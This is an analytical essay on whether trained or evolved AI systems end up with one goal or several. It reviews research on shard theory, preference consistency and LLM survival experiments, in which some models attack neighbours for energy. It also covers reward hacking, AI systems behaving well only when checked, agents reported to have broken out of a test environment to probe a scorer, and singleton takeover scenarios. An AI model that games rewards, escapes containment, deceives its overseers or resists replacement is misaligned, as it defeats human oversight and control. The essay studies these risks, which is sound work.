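The three models would score equally on the training tasks, so selection among whole agents could not favour any of them. Training doesn't favour one either. It strengthens every computation that contributed to a rewarded action, and the final balance among those computations depends on where the model started, which for a language model is whatever it absorbed from human writing.

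Real motives are unlikely to be single numbers like these, but the example shows how one model could acquire two motives even when having two is no better for survival than having one. Developers also often add a small penalty on the squares of a network's parameters. In this example, the penalty would favour splitting the strength evenly between the two motives, since 2² + 2² is 8 while 4² + 0² is 16, although other network designs favour concentrating it in one.

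Developers can also look for a conflict between motives and train on it, which nature can't do. If they added training cases in which a change passes the tests but breaks the program, and rewarded the model for holding the change back, training would raise a and lower b. They can do this only for conflicts they have thought of.

The rewards used to train AI models may confuse means with ends. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. For example, people who rate a model's answers might reward it for asking questions because they believe questions lead to better answers. The model could then learn to treat asking questions as a final end, and ask them even when they don't help.

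When models learn by competing with one another, what earns a reward depends on what their rivals do. This makes competition the form of training closest to natural selection, although developers still decide what counts as winning.

### Does a trained model want its reward?

If training on a single number made a model want that number, the model would be a single-goal agent. Alex Turner argued against this expectation in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. Turner instead expects training to produce agents that want things like the pizza they are rewarded for eating, because reward changes which computations a network performs, and this doesn't by itself make the network want reward. In 2023 he added a note limiting the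 essay to methods that adjust behaviour directly, without planning ahead in a model of the world.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern disagreed, arguing that a broad range of learning algorithms do aim at reward, according to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question that asks for proofs or experiments on the matter. AlphaZero, which plays board games by searching ahead for winning positions, is a case in which the designers built in that aim.

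Critics of Turner also point to reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn its reward without doing the task. This behaviour fits both views. A model with the strengths 0.5 and 3.5 would submit broken programs that pass the tests, even if it had no concept of reward. Researchers could tell it apart from a reward optimizer only by offering it a choice between passing the tests for no reward and failing them for a reward.

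The essay *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* separates the states an agent aims at from the measure that shaped those aims. Once training stops, the measure no longer changes the model, which keeps pursuing the aims it has. People keep learning, so the measure continues to shape their aims while they pursue them. The essay also holds that humans are born with very few aims, such as suckling, and learn the rest from feedback. If so, human motives are more like a trained model's than Rayo and Robson's theory of inherited tastes suggests.

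### Many motives, or one that absorbs them

In 2022, Turner and Quintin Pope developed shard theory, which is an argument for several motives. When a small child tastes juice, the sweetness triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the computations that were active just before, such as noticing the juice and reaching for it. After enough repetitions the child has a "shard", a learned influence on decisions that becomes active when juice is around. Rewards in other situations create other shards. Once the child can plan, the juice shard may steer it towards plans that lead to juice, while other shards steer it towards other ends, and none of these ends needs to be a means to another.

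The theory explains how a single reward signal could produce several final ends, as in the example with the tests, but it gives less reason to expect those ends to last. As a learner gets better at seeing what different situations have in common, it may begin to merge its separate ends.

Richard Ngo describes such a merger in *Value systematization* (2023). An agent systematises its values when it learns to represent them as examples or special cases of simpler, broader values. For instance, a model might have learned to answer honestly, to admit its mistakes and to report faults in its own code. If it came to see all three as cases of keeping people well informed, it would have one final end instead of three. The old values would be instances of the new one rather than means to it, but they would lose their independent influence. The new value would allow a misleading simplification if that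 kept people better informed overall. Ngo considers this process the most plausible way for highly capable AI systems to acquire broad, misaligned goals that give them a reason to take over.

Some readers asked why an agent would bother to resolve conflicts between its values, since people often act on whichever value feels stronger at the time and see nothing to repair. One reply was that very capable minds will probably be able to inspect their own thinking, and so might want to remove the conflict themselves. Another reader doubted that even convinced utilitarians have fully merged their values into one. Many of them, he said, seemed to have a talkative part that believes in one value and fights with the other parts, sometimes suppressing them. If he is right, an agent could describe itself as having a single value long before that value controlled its behaviour.

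### Goals that an observer infers

The distinction between what an agent does and how it represents its aims also appears in a 2026 argument against the orthogonality thesis. A revealed goal is one an observer infers from the way something persists or spreads, so even a growing ice crystal has a revealed goal. An internal goal is one the agent represents in its own model of the world. A worm with 302 neurons can avoid heat and cold, but it can't want a job because it has no concept of one. Since every agent is smaller than the world it inhabits, some goals will always be too large for it to represent.

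On this view, selection shapes beliefs and goals together. It gave animals proxies for fitness that they could represent, and training should likewise give AI models proxies for reward that they can represent. Only some combinations of beliefs and goals are therefore likely to occur, which would help people predict or shape a model's goals.

One commenter replied that the strong orthogonality thesis already allows for goals that are hard to compute, and that these include goals that are hard to represent. The paperclip example also still holds, since any current language model can represent paperclips. We can learn little about how many final ends an agent has from limits on what it can represent, since even a simple creature might have one proxy for reproduction or ten.

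Another objection is specific to language models. People may need a fairly stable set of beliefs to organise what they do, but a language model can write in almost any voice. The commenter who raised this expects a model to develop behaviour that fits its training and justify it with whatever story is convenient. A model that had learned to exploit its rewards might present itself as a security consultant in one conversation and an over-literal genie in the next. If the commenter is right, a model's statements about its values are weak evidence of what causes its behaviour, and much of the experimental evidence consists of such statements.

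### How consistent are models' preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They gave each outcome x a score with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and chose the scores that best fitted the formula

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

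where Φ is the normal curve's way of turning a gap in scores into a probability. A good fit means that the choices resemble those of an agent with one overall ranking.

Larger models fitted better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples were circular, like the preferences of Omohundro's traveller. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time.

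A consistent ranking can include many ends, and these rankings covered human lives, money, animals and the future of AI systems. The score for N units of a good rose roughly as a ln N + b, so each extra unit added less than the one before. If the scores for two goods added up, with a at 0.6 for one and 0.4 for the other, an agent that could turn 100 units of a resource into either good would split them 60 to 40, and so pursue both ends. But each question set one good against another, so the answers don't show how a model values combinations of goods.

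Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value situations for what they lead to. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two final ones, and stated how likely each start was to lead to each ending. Larger models tended to score a starting situation according to its likely endings. This pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities. So some of these stated preferences are for things the models have learned to value as means to an end.

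Larger models also ranked futures lower when their own preferences had changed in them, especially when the change was large. That could reflect goal preservation, but it could also come from human writing, which is full of people and fictional machines that dread losing themselves. Mazeika and colleagues say the result doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values. They also found that larger models from different developers have similar rankings, and they suspect the cause is overlapping pre-training text. This similarity is easier to explain by shared human opinions than by ends that each developer's rewards created separately.

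*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on a smaller scale, with 50 outcomes and five models. The models made their choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. Each model made 122,500 choices. The overall ranking changed little between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means the same order. But on average 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate at which a model would trade one for the other was 2.47 times the lowest.

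Preferences about AI systems also changed with the context. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other contexts.

Shard theory would predict these shifts, since different situations should activate different motives. A model with the single aim of writing what its user wants would also show them, because a Reddit post and a school essay call for different opinions. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the model's preferences change or only its guess about what the user expects. They think the variation probably comes from pre-training on text by communities with different values.

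In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) kept the context fixed and varied the outcomes. Someone who prefers saving 100 lives to winning a prize should also prefer saving 1,000 lives to winning it. To test models for this kind of consistency, the researchers built 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each a more attractive version of the one below it. Models chose between each statement and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. For a given ladder and alternative, a model passed only if it never became less likely to choose the ladder's statement as the statements improved.

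| Model | Passed without reasoning first | Passed with reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

This test is severe, because a model fails if it chooses the better statement even one time fewer out of 20. The low scores are therefore compatible with the earlier study's finding that circular preferences are rare. The effect of reasoning is more informative. The smallest model did better with reasoning than the largest did without it, so a model may produce much of its consistency while working out an answer. A model with a stored set of final ends should need less reasoning to be consistent.

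Models' choices between earlier and later rewards are similarly fragile. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and larger sums later followed a smooth curve, but they excluded models without a consistent curve from their main analysis. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) looked for the exact point at which Qwen3 models switched from the earlier reward to the later one, and concluded that these models lack the stable time preferences that people have.

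### Will a model work for what it prefers?

An agent with a final end should look for means to achieve it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this in seven models. They first confirmed that the models ranked outcomes consistently, using scores fitted to the models' choices, which correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. The models then wrote two versions each of essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations. For one version, the researchers told the model that if the piece won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome it ranked highly. For the other, the sponsor would fund an outcome it ranked low. A panel of language models that had not seen the prompts judged which version was better.

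The researchers also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the models could do better or worse work:

| Version of the prompt | Compared with | How often its piece won |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | No such urging | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

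The figure for preferred outcomes is close enough to 50 per cent to be chance. The models could have tried harder, since urging them improved their work, but they did not do so to get the outcomes they had said they preferred. An agent that valued these outcomes for their own sake and believed the offer would have tried harder.

A model may doubt that the sponsor exists, but the promises had some effect, since promises of harmful outcomes made the work worse. Another weakness is that many of the low-ranked outcomes were also good, such as saving lives in a less favoured country, so the difference may have been too small to matter. That can't fully explain the result, because models worked no better for preferred outcomes than when offered nothing. Zhou and Ackerman also cite earlier work in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and their refusals. The rankings may therefore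 influence what a model recommends without giving it a goal to work towards.

### Mistakes that serve no goal

An agent that steadily pursues the wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far this is true. They gave models the same task many times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

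Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how widely the answers scatter around their average. They measure incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. If a model's answers average 3 too high with a variance of 1, the error is 10 (3² + 1) and the incoherence is 0.1. If the answers are right on average with a variance of 10, the error is still 10 but the incoherence is 1.

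Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, adapting the measure to each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors became. This held even when comparing shorter and longer attempts at the same question, which had similar accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

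We can't tell from their measure how many ends a model has. A model that wants only to give the right answer may guess differently every time if it has no idea what that answer is, while a model with ten final ends and a fixed way of trading them off would give the same answer every time.

In one of their own experiments, networks behaved incoherently even though they had only one objective to learn. They trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, which means they learned where to go sooner than they learned to keep going there.

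The tasks also had correct answers, and the researchers believe the training rewarded roughly the right things. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent error could come to dominate as models improve.

### Do language models try to survive?

Survival is the end that arguments from selection most often predict. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave eight language models control of agents on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stand still. Food restores 50, and an agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can also share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions explain these rules but don't tell the agents to survive.

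When food was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to. However, the prompt listed reproduction as one of six possible actions and included information about each agent's parent and descendants. The model could have chosen reproduction by following the usual pattern of stories about creatures on a grid, without any desire for offspring.

In the harshest trials, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, and the two Gemini models each attacked in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials. When the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent.

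All these percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials of each kind. With so few trials, chance alone would produce a gap as large as GPT-4o's about 8 per cent of the time. Masumori and Ikegami take the fall as a sign of a genuine survival instinct, which the model sets aside when it is only playing. But the model may simply be continuing a different kind of story when the prompt is about a game than when it is about death and killing.

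The researchers attribute the behaviour to the reasoning about survival found throughout human writing, and they leave open whether the models have formed a real goal. A motive that began as imitation could still be a final end, but only if it kept guiding the model's behaviour when the wording and the setting changed. GPT-4o's apparent desire to live did not meet this condition. The models in the experiment date from 2024 and 2025, so later ones may behave differently.

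In another experiment, the agents had 20 steps to fetch treasure from the north. In one version, the path went through poison, and the prompt warned that an agent that stepped on it would die soon. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always went for the treasure when the path was safe, but did so in only a third of the poison trials. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went for it in every poison trial.

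An agent that wanted only the treasure would also have stayed back if it expected to die in the poison, so staying back doesn't show that an agent put its life before the task. The agents that always went ahead got an average of only 6.7 squares north through the poison, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe path, so they apparently died on the way. The agents that walked into the poison may have been following the instruction to go north without pursuing the treasure or their own survival very far.

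A more informative experiment would let an agent complete its task by dying, for example by pressing a switch that delivers the treasure to its user and destroys the agent. Only an agent that valued survival for its own sake would have a reason to refuse. Researchers could then check whether it still refused when they described the same choice as a game, a factory procedure or a software update.

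## When is selection on final ends weak or absent?

Competition seems bound to punish any end that uses up resources. Suppose two lineages of AI systems would grow equally fast if they reinvested everything, but one of them diverts 1 per cent of its resources to making paperclips in every period. After t periods, its size relative to its rival is 0.99^t:

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37 and 0.99^500 ≈ 0.007.

The paperclip makers fall to 37 per cent of their rival's size after 100 periods and to 0.7 per cent after 500. Arithmetic like this underlies Berglas's claim that only the goal of existing would survive. But the arithmetic assumes that agents with different ends use their resources differently, pass those ends on, and have rivals for long enough.

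### Ends that can wait

A patient lineage that wants paperclips would reinvest everything until it had gathered all the resources it could, and only then start making paperclips. In the meantime it diverts nothing from growth, so the growth gap disappears.

Storing a final goal takes very few resources. A self-copying space probe would already need huge stores of information about engineering and navigation. If instructions about what to build at the end slowed it by one part in a trillion, then after travelling 10 billion light-years it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind a rival without them, and luck in finding suitable stars would make a far larger difference.

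The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues in *Why might the future be good?* (2013) that any agent that cares about the distant future has a reason to survive, gather resources and defend itself, whatever its ends are. He expects selection among such agents to favour patience but not any of their other values. For example, if two agents start with equal resources, and one spends 1 per cent of its resources on its ends in each period while the other spends 2 per cent, the first will have about 160 times as much as the second after 500 periods.

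Selection acts on final ends here, because how much an agent cares about later periods is part of what it wants. But selection does not favour having more or fewer ends. An agent that wanted both paperclips and thumbtacks in the far future would do as well as one that wanted only paperclips.

Christiano argues that animals are not like this because they rarely plan towards distant outcomes and can't copy their values into their young. He sees something similar in human organisations. Those that value expansion for its own sake expand aggressively, while others find it hard to expand as a means to other ends without compromising their values. AI systems that plan poorly might resemble organisations in this respect.

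A commenter objected that agents with stable, long-range goals might be too inefficient to survive among rivals with cruder designs. Christiano had replied to an earlier version of this objection by arguing that a competitor unable to reason about the future could win in the long run only through an irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else. This exception is serious because one such victory would be enough.

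### Ends that cannot wait

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines how far the argument from patience extends. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can goodness compete?*, starts from what Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption: an agent with good values can copy whatever its rivals do and differ from them only in how it finally uses its resources. Carlsmith lists several ways in which this could fail:

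- The agent refuses to lie or steal, and its rivals don't.
- It has to protect something fragile, such as human bodies.
- It spends resources on making sure that its successors share its values, while its rivals don't mind what their successors want.
- It stops to reflect, and less cautious rivals get ahead.

An agent can't put off being honest until the competition is over, so the calculation about waste applies to honesty in full. If honesty reduces an agent's growth by 1 per cent and brings nothing in return, competition will select against honesty for as long as the agent has rivals. Honesty may, however, earn enough trust to make up for the lost growth. The same agent could also value paperclips and thumbtacks without any disadvantage, provided it could postpone pursuing both. Whether competition would simplify a mixture of ends therefore depends on which ends are in it.

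Carlsmith's hardest case is a rival with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose a coloniser can burn all the resources of one galaxy to travel fast enough to claim three galaxies that would otherwise go to someone else. A paperclip maximiser will also burn the galaxy, because it ends up with more material. But once burning a galaxy gains only a fifth of another one on average, the paperclip maximiser stops, while the locust-like rival continues.

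The locust, which values growth for its own sake, ends up with more territory than the paperclip maximiser, which values growth as a means, but with fewer usable resources left in it. The locust therefore has the advantage if selection rewards territory, and the paperclip maximiser does better if selection rewards usable resources. Two paperclip maximisers that saw their race was wasting galaxies could also agree to slow down, but the locust would refuse such an agreement because it has nothing to gain from it.

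Carlsmith thinks competition may steadily push agents toward the locust's values, since an agent that comes to value useful things for themselves may gain an edge. But he conceded to a questioner that he could pick the most awkward rival from all possible value systems, and real competition might never produce that rival. He also doubts that agents can be ranked in a single order of competitiveness. For example, a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land.

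### Does the waiting ever end?

If competition never stops, a patient agent's final end may survive selection without the agent ever acting on it. Suppose an agent's resources double every year, and it cares equally about paperclips whenever they exist. Waiting another year always doubles the number it can make, so if no year is the last, it waits for ever and makes none.

The race for new territory should end, at least in space, because the universe's expansion is carrying distant galaxies out of reach and so limits what any coloniser can claim. As colonisers near that limit, extra speed gains them less and less, and a patient agent can start to use what it has.

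Whether an agent can use resources for an end such as making paperclips and still hold off its rivals depends on how hard it is to defend itself. If attacking takes ten times the resources of defending, an agent can hold off a rival of its own size with a tenth of its resources and use the rest for paperclips. If attack and defence take equal resources, the agent has to match everything its rival commits, and a rival that cares only about growth can commit everything. One reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defenders would have the advantage in space at about 80 per cent, because attackers would have to cross large distances. The same reader noted that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets, which would make defence harder.

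Selection also doesn't preserve an end that an agent postpones. Natural selection weeds out harmful mutations only in traits that affect survival or reproduction, so unused organs tend to decay. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, by the AI governance researcher Guive Assadi, compares the loss of unused goals in digital minds with the loss of feet in the ancestors of whales. If one copy in a thousand lost its interest in paperclips in each generation, and the loss didn't affect how well it fared, half of the lineage would have lost that interest after about 690 generations. An agent that postpones its goal therefore has to protect it from copying errors as well as from rivals.

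### Copies that are too poor or too good

Ends that affect success still have to pass from one generation to the next. In an essay about companies and tiny self-copying machines, Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, objects to the common idea that limited resources and competing replicators are enough for evolution. He lists what it takes to build complex adaptations:

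- things that replicate
- substantial variation in their characteristics
- substantial variation in how much they reproduce
- a lasting correlation between the two
- faithful inheritance over many generations
- frequent births, so that newcomers make up much of the breeding population
- many rounds in which all of this stays true.

Companies compete and sometimes fail, but a company's offshoot may have little in common with it, because much of a company's character comes from its leaders, who can't be copied. Suppose selection adds one unit per generation, but each generation keeps only half of what set its parents apart from the average. The total gain is then 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds 2, however long selection continues. With perfect inheritance, the total after 100 generations would be 100. Bankruptcy removes some badly designed companies, but the designs come from people rather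 than from selection.

Selection can also fail because copying is too reliable. Yudkowsky describes a proposal to encrypt the instructions inside self-copying machines so that changing a single bit would scramble all the instructions. An error would then produce a machine that didn't work instead of one that worked slightly differently, so there would be no working variants for selection to act on.

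Hendrycks argues that AI development falls between these extremes and meets Lewontin's three conditions. Developers and users adapt models to different tasks, so models vary in their goals as well as their skill. New systems inherit from old ones when developers modify existing code, reuse data and training methods, or train one system to imitate another. Companies copy the designs that succeed. Hendrycks imagines a business that replaces the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". Its AI system has more options than a law-abiding one, so the business wins more contracts and others imitate it.

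Hendrycks and Yudkowsky can both be right, because Lewontin's conditions are enough for some selection to occur, while Yudkowsky's describe what selection needs to build something complicated. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that some dangerous changes are simple. If self-copying machines had a circuit to stop them multiplying, a single mutation that disabled it in one machine could let that machine's descendants take over. Dropping a restraint such as obedience to the law could be equally simple, but building a new set of drives and a way to balance them might take many steps. Brief or crude selection is therefore more likely to remove ends from an agent than to give it a lasting mixture of them. A language model that already has a detailed idea of what survival means could be an exception, if a small change would be enough to make it value survival.

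Better copying of values would also expose ends to selection. Christiano points out that people pass on their values so unreliably that selection can hardly act on those values. If machines could give their successors exactly the values they chose, accidents would be less likely to change each lineage's ends, but lineages with different ends could compete over many generations.

Even if AI development meets every condition, Hendrycks's argument is mostly about behaviour. He stresses that selfish behaviour doesn't require selfish intentions, and he expects many systems to protect themselves as a means to their other goals. A single-goal agent would fit this prediction.

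### When people do the selecting

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think AI systems are in the position of dogs rather than wolves. A wolf that bites strangers may do well in a forest, but a dog that does so is unlikely to have many puppies. *The Selfish Machine* answers only the argument from natural selection and sets aside Omohundro's argument from convergent drives. In a shorter version of the paper, they accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that this makes it much like evolution in the wild. They use a scheme from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith that places processes on a range from marginal to typical cases of natural selection, based on features such as how faithfully things reproduce.

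In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry describes today's AI systems as fully domesticated. Evolved creatures keep a set of drives, including self-preservation, in every situation, whereas he thinks AI systems have narrow targets that depend on the context. He accepts that evolution in the wild could produce systems with drives of their own, but expects this to take millions of rounds of selection and reproduction. His view implies that we should expect agents with several lasting ends, including survival, from uncontrolled evolution but not from current AI development.

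Selection by people acts on what people can see, so it is no better than competition at separating agents that behave alike. Three biologists and AI researchers who had warned about "evolvable AI" have argued that people can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour. Boudry answers that dog breeders had the same limitation for thousands of years and still got tame dogs. But a dog doesn't know what the breeder is looking for. An AI system that knew what people were looking for could behave well whenever it expected someone to be checking. People would then keep two systems with quite different final ends, because both seemed equally well behaved.

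Boudry also argues that a deployed language model gains nothing from deceiving anyone, since its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. That may be true of a single running copy, but developers respond to what customers buy when they decide which models to keep and what to build next. If customers keep buying a model that flatters them, its successors are likely to flatter them too.

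The same process could favour systems that are hard to switch off, even if those systems have no goals. Suppose a company runs equal numbers of two kinds of system. Each year it retires 10 per cent of the ordinary ones, but only 5 per cent of those its operations have come to depend on. If it replaces none of them, the second kind will make up about three quarters of the remaining systems after 20 years.

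Markets might stop such systems from spreading. Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, models an economy of AI machines, profit-seeking firms and consumers. He calls a market equilibrium evolutionarily stable if market forces contain the spread of a few machines whose code has changed slightly. An owner has good reason to scrap a machine that secretly keeps 1 per cent of its output for itself, but only if the loss shows up in the accounts. If the machine also produces 2 per cent more than its competitors, the owner may prefer to keep it.

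Domestication would turn into selection for self-preservation if systems could copy themselves without permission, or if it became impractical for people to retire the ones they distrusted. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A reader of Boudry's essay took this as evidence of self-preservation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the attack seemed mainly meant to find out how the test's scorer worked, which suggests that the attack was a means to some further end. For an escape like this to start evolution in the wild, the escaped systems would have to keep running, make copies, and pass on whatever had helped them do so. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents for this reason.

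Even under uncontrolled copying, survival might not become a final end. Such copying would favour ends that extend into the future, and survival is only one of those. A system that cares only about today's task has no reason to resist replacement tomorrow, so it would lose to one that valued its own survival. But a patient paperclip maximiser would also resist replacement by anything that didn't care about paperclips.

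### A winner with no rivals

Competition between agents stops if one of them wins completely and becomes a singleton. This could be a single AI system, a world government, or a group of powers that have bound themselves to act as one. Miller and colleagues expected a system far more powerful than any other to be under little pressure to change its goal, and the same would be true of a singleton. If it keeps the same ends indefinitely, they are locked in. Those ends would depend on who won and how. An agent that won alone could have a single odd goal, while a coalition might lock in a compromise between many goals.

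Assadi thinks three things could prevent what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. They are a singleton, strong coordination between separate powers, and a defensive advantage large enough for each power to ignore its rivals. If he is right that preventing an evolutionary future requires at least one of these, its minimum probability is the chance that all three are absent. Suppose someone puts the chance of a world government at 40 per cent, the chance of strong coordination if there is no world government at 40 per cent, and the chance of a strong defensive advantage if there is neither at 50 per cent. The chance of having none of them is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 18 per cent.

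Competition can reshape the world without changing what anyone ultimately wants. Assadi's example is farming, which supported larger populations than hunting and gathering. Farmers therefore tended to win fights over land, even though early on they were less well fed and more prone to disease. Hunters who took up farming to keep their land could have gone on wanting the same things. An evolutionary future might likewise leave AI systems with their original ends while forcing them all into the same way of life.

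*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* responds to the prospect of lock-in by arguing that even a singleton would have to keep watching for threats. It also argues that there is a contradiction in an agent that is reflective enough to defeat all its rivals but never notices that its goal is an accident of training.

A singleton has reason to be intelligent because it needs to hold on to power, but it doesn't have to value intelligence for its own sake. A paperclip maximiser could study every possible threat to protect its paperclips. It would also still have reason to preserve its goal after learning that the goal began as an accident.

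The reply is stronger if a singleton can't control its own parts. An agent spread across many stars would have to let distant parts act without waiting for instructions, since messages between them would take years. Any parts that put more into their own growth could gradually take over from parts that deferred to the centre. Carlsmith raises a similar worry when he asks whether anyone who wanted to stop harmful competition would have to shut down selection at every level, including conflicts inside the system.

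Assadi gives reasons to think that an advanced AI system could prevent this. It wouldn't age or die, it could store complex values without loss, and it could return to an earlier version of itself if its goals began to drift. Human governments have none of these advantages, so their failure to preserve their founders' values is weak evidence that such a system would fail too. Even a perfectly stable singleton might eventually meet another civilisation, and competition would resume. Carlsmith guesses that life is too rare for this to happen.

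### How many generations?

Selection may not have time to accomplish much. Yudkowsky reports that a new gene with a 3 per cent advantage has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through a population, and takes hundreds of generations if it succeeds. Self-copying machines could run out of material well before then. If a one-kilogram machine and its copies doubled in number every generation, their total mass would equal that of the Earth after about 82 generations, and that of all the ordinary matter in the observable universe after fewer than 180.

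During a rapid expansion lasting 82 generations, a variant that made 1 per cent more copies per generation than the others would grow only from one in a million machines to about two in a million. A variant that tripled in every generation while the others doubled would grow from one in a million to half of the population in about 34 generations. Rapid expansion therefore gives selection little time to act on small differences between ends, but selection could quickly remove an end that was a serious handicap.

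Once the material runs out, selection continues only if new machines keep replacing old ones. Hendrycks expects AI systems to go through millions or even billions of generations in a human lifetime. But selection also requires each version to last long enough for its advantages to affect the outcome. If an AI system edited itself a thousand times an hour, markets and wars would be too slow to select among individual edits. A quick test could select among them, and the edits would then adapt the system to the test.

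Conditions must also stay similar for long enough. Assadi points out that when technology changes quickly, practices that suit one period go out of date before they can spread everywhere. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson imagines the opposite situation, in which colonists spread through space after a million years of research, when technology has almost stopped improving and is available to nearly everyone. Small advantages would then have a very long time to add up.

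Error correction can make accidental changes to stored goals extremely rare. Suppose a system's values take up a billion bits, and each bit has a one in a million chance of changing each time the system copies itself. Every copy would contain about 1,000 errors. If the system stored seven versions and settled each bit by majority vote, an error would get through only about once in 30 trillion copies, provided the errors were independent.

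This protects the stored values but not the agent's interpretation of them, which may still shift as its world-model changes. Reverting to an earlier version would restore the old interpretation, but could also erase what the system had learned since. In fierce competition, a lineage that reverted often might fall behind one that let its values drift.

### Where selection acts

| Condition | Selection on final ends | Likely effect on ends |
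|---|---|---|
| Agents with different ends behave alike because those ends can wait | Absent | One end or several can last |
| Patient agents compete with impatient ones for a long time | Strong | Patience spreads, whatever the patient agents want |
| An end needs constant attention and brings no advantage in return | Strong if competition is close and lasting | Agents lose that end |
| Valuing growth for itself leads agents to take gains that others refuse | Strong if those gains decide who lasts | Growth may displace other ends |
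| Defence is much cheaper than attack | Weak | Agents can afford ends that have nothing to do with competing |
| Successors barely resemble their predecessors | Weak | Gains from selection soon fade |
| All copies have identical, protected ends | Absent | The original ends last |
| People choose systems by their visible behaviour | Weak, though selection on behaviour may be strong | Different ends can lie behind the same good behaviour |
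| Systems copy themselves freely for many generations, and their ends affect their success | Strong | Ends that reach into the future spread |
| A singleton controls its parts and successors | Absent | The winner's ends are locked in |
| A singleton's parts vary and compete | Weak at first, possibly strong later | Parts that favour their own growth may take over |
| Only a few generations pass | Weak, unless an end makes a large difference | Most ends survive, apart from serious handicaps |
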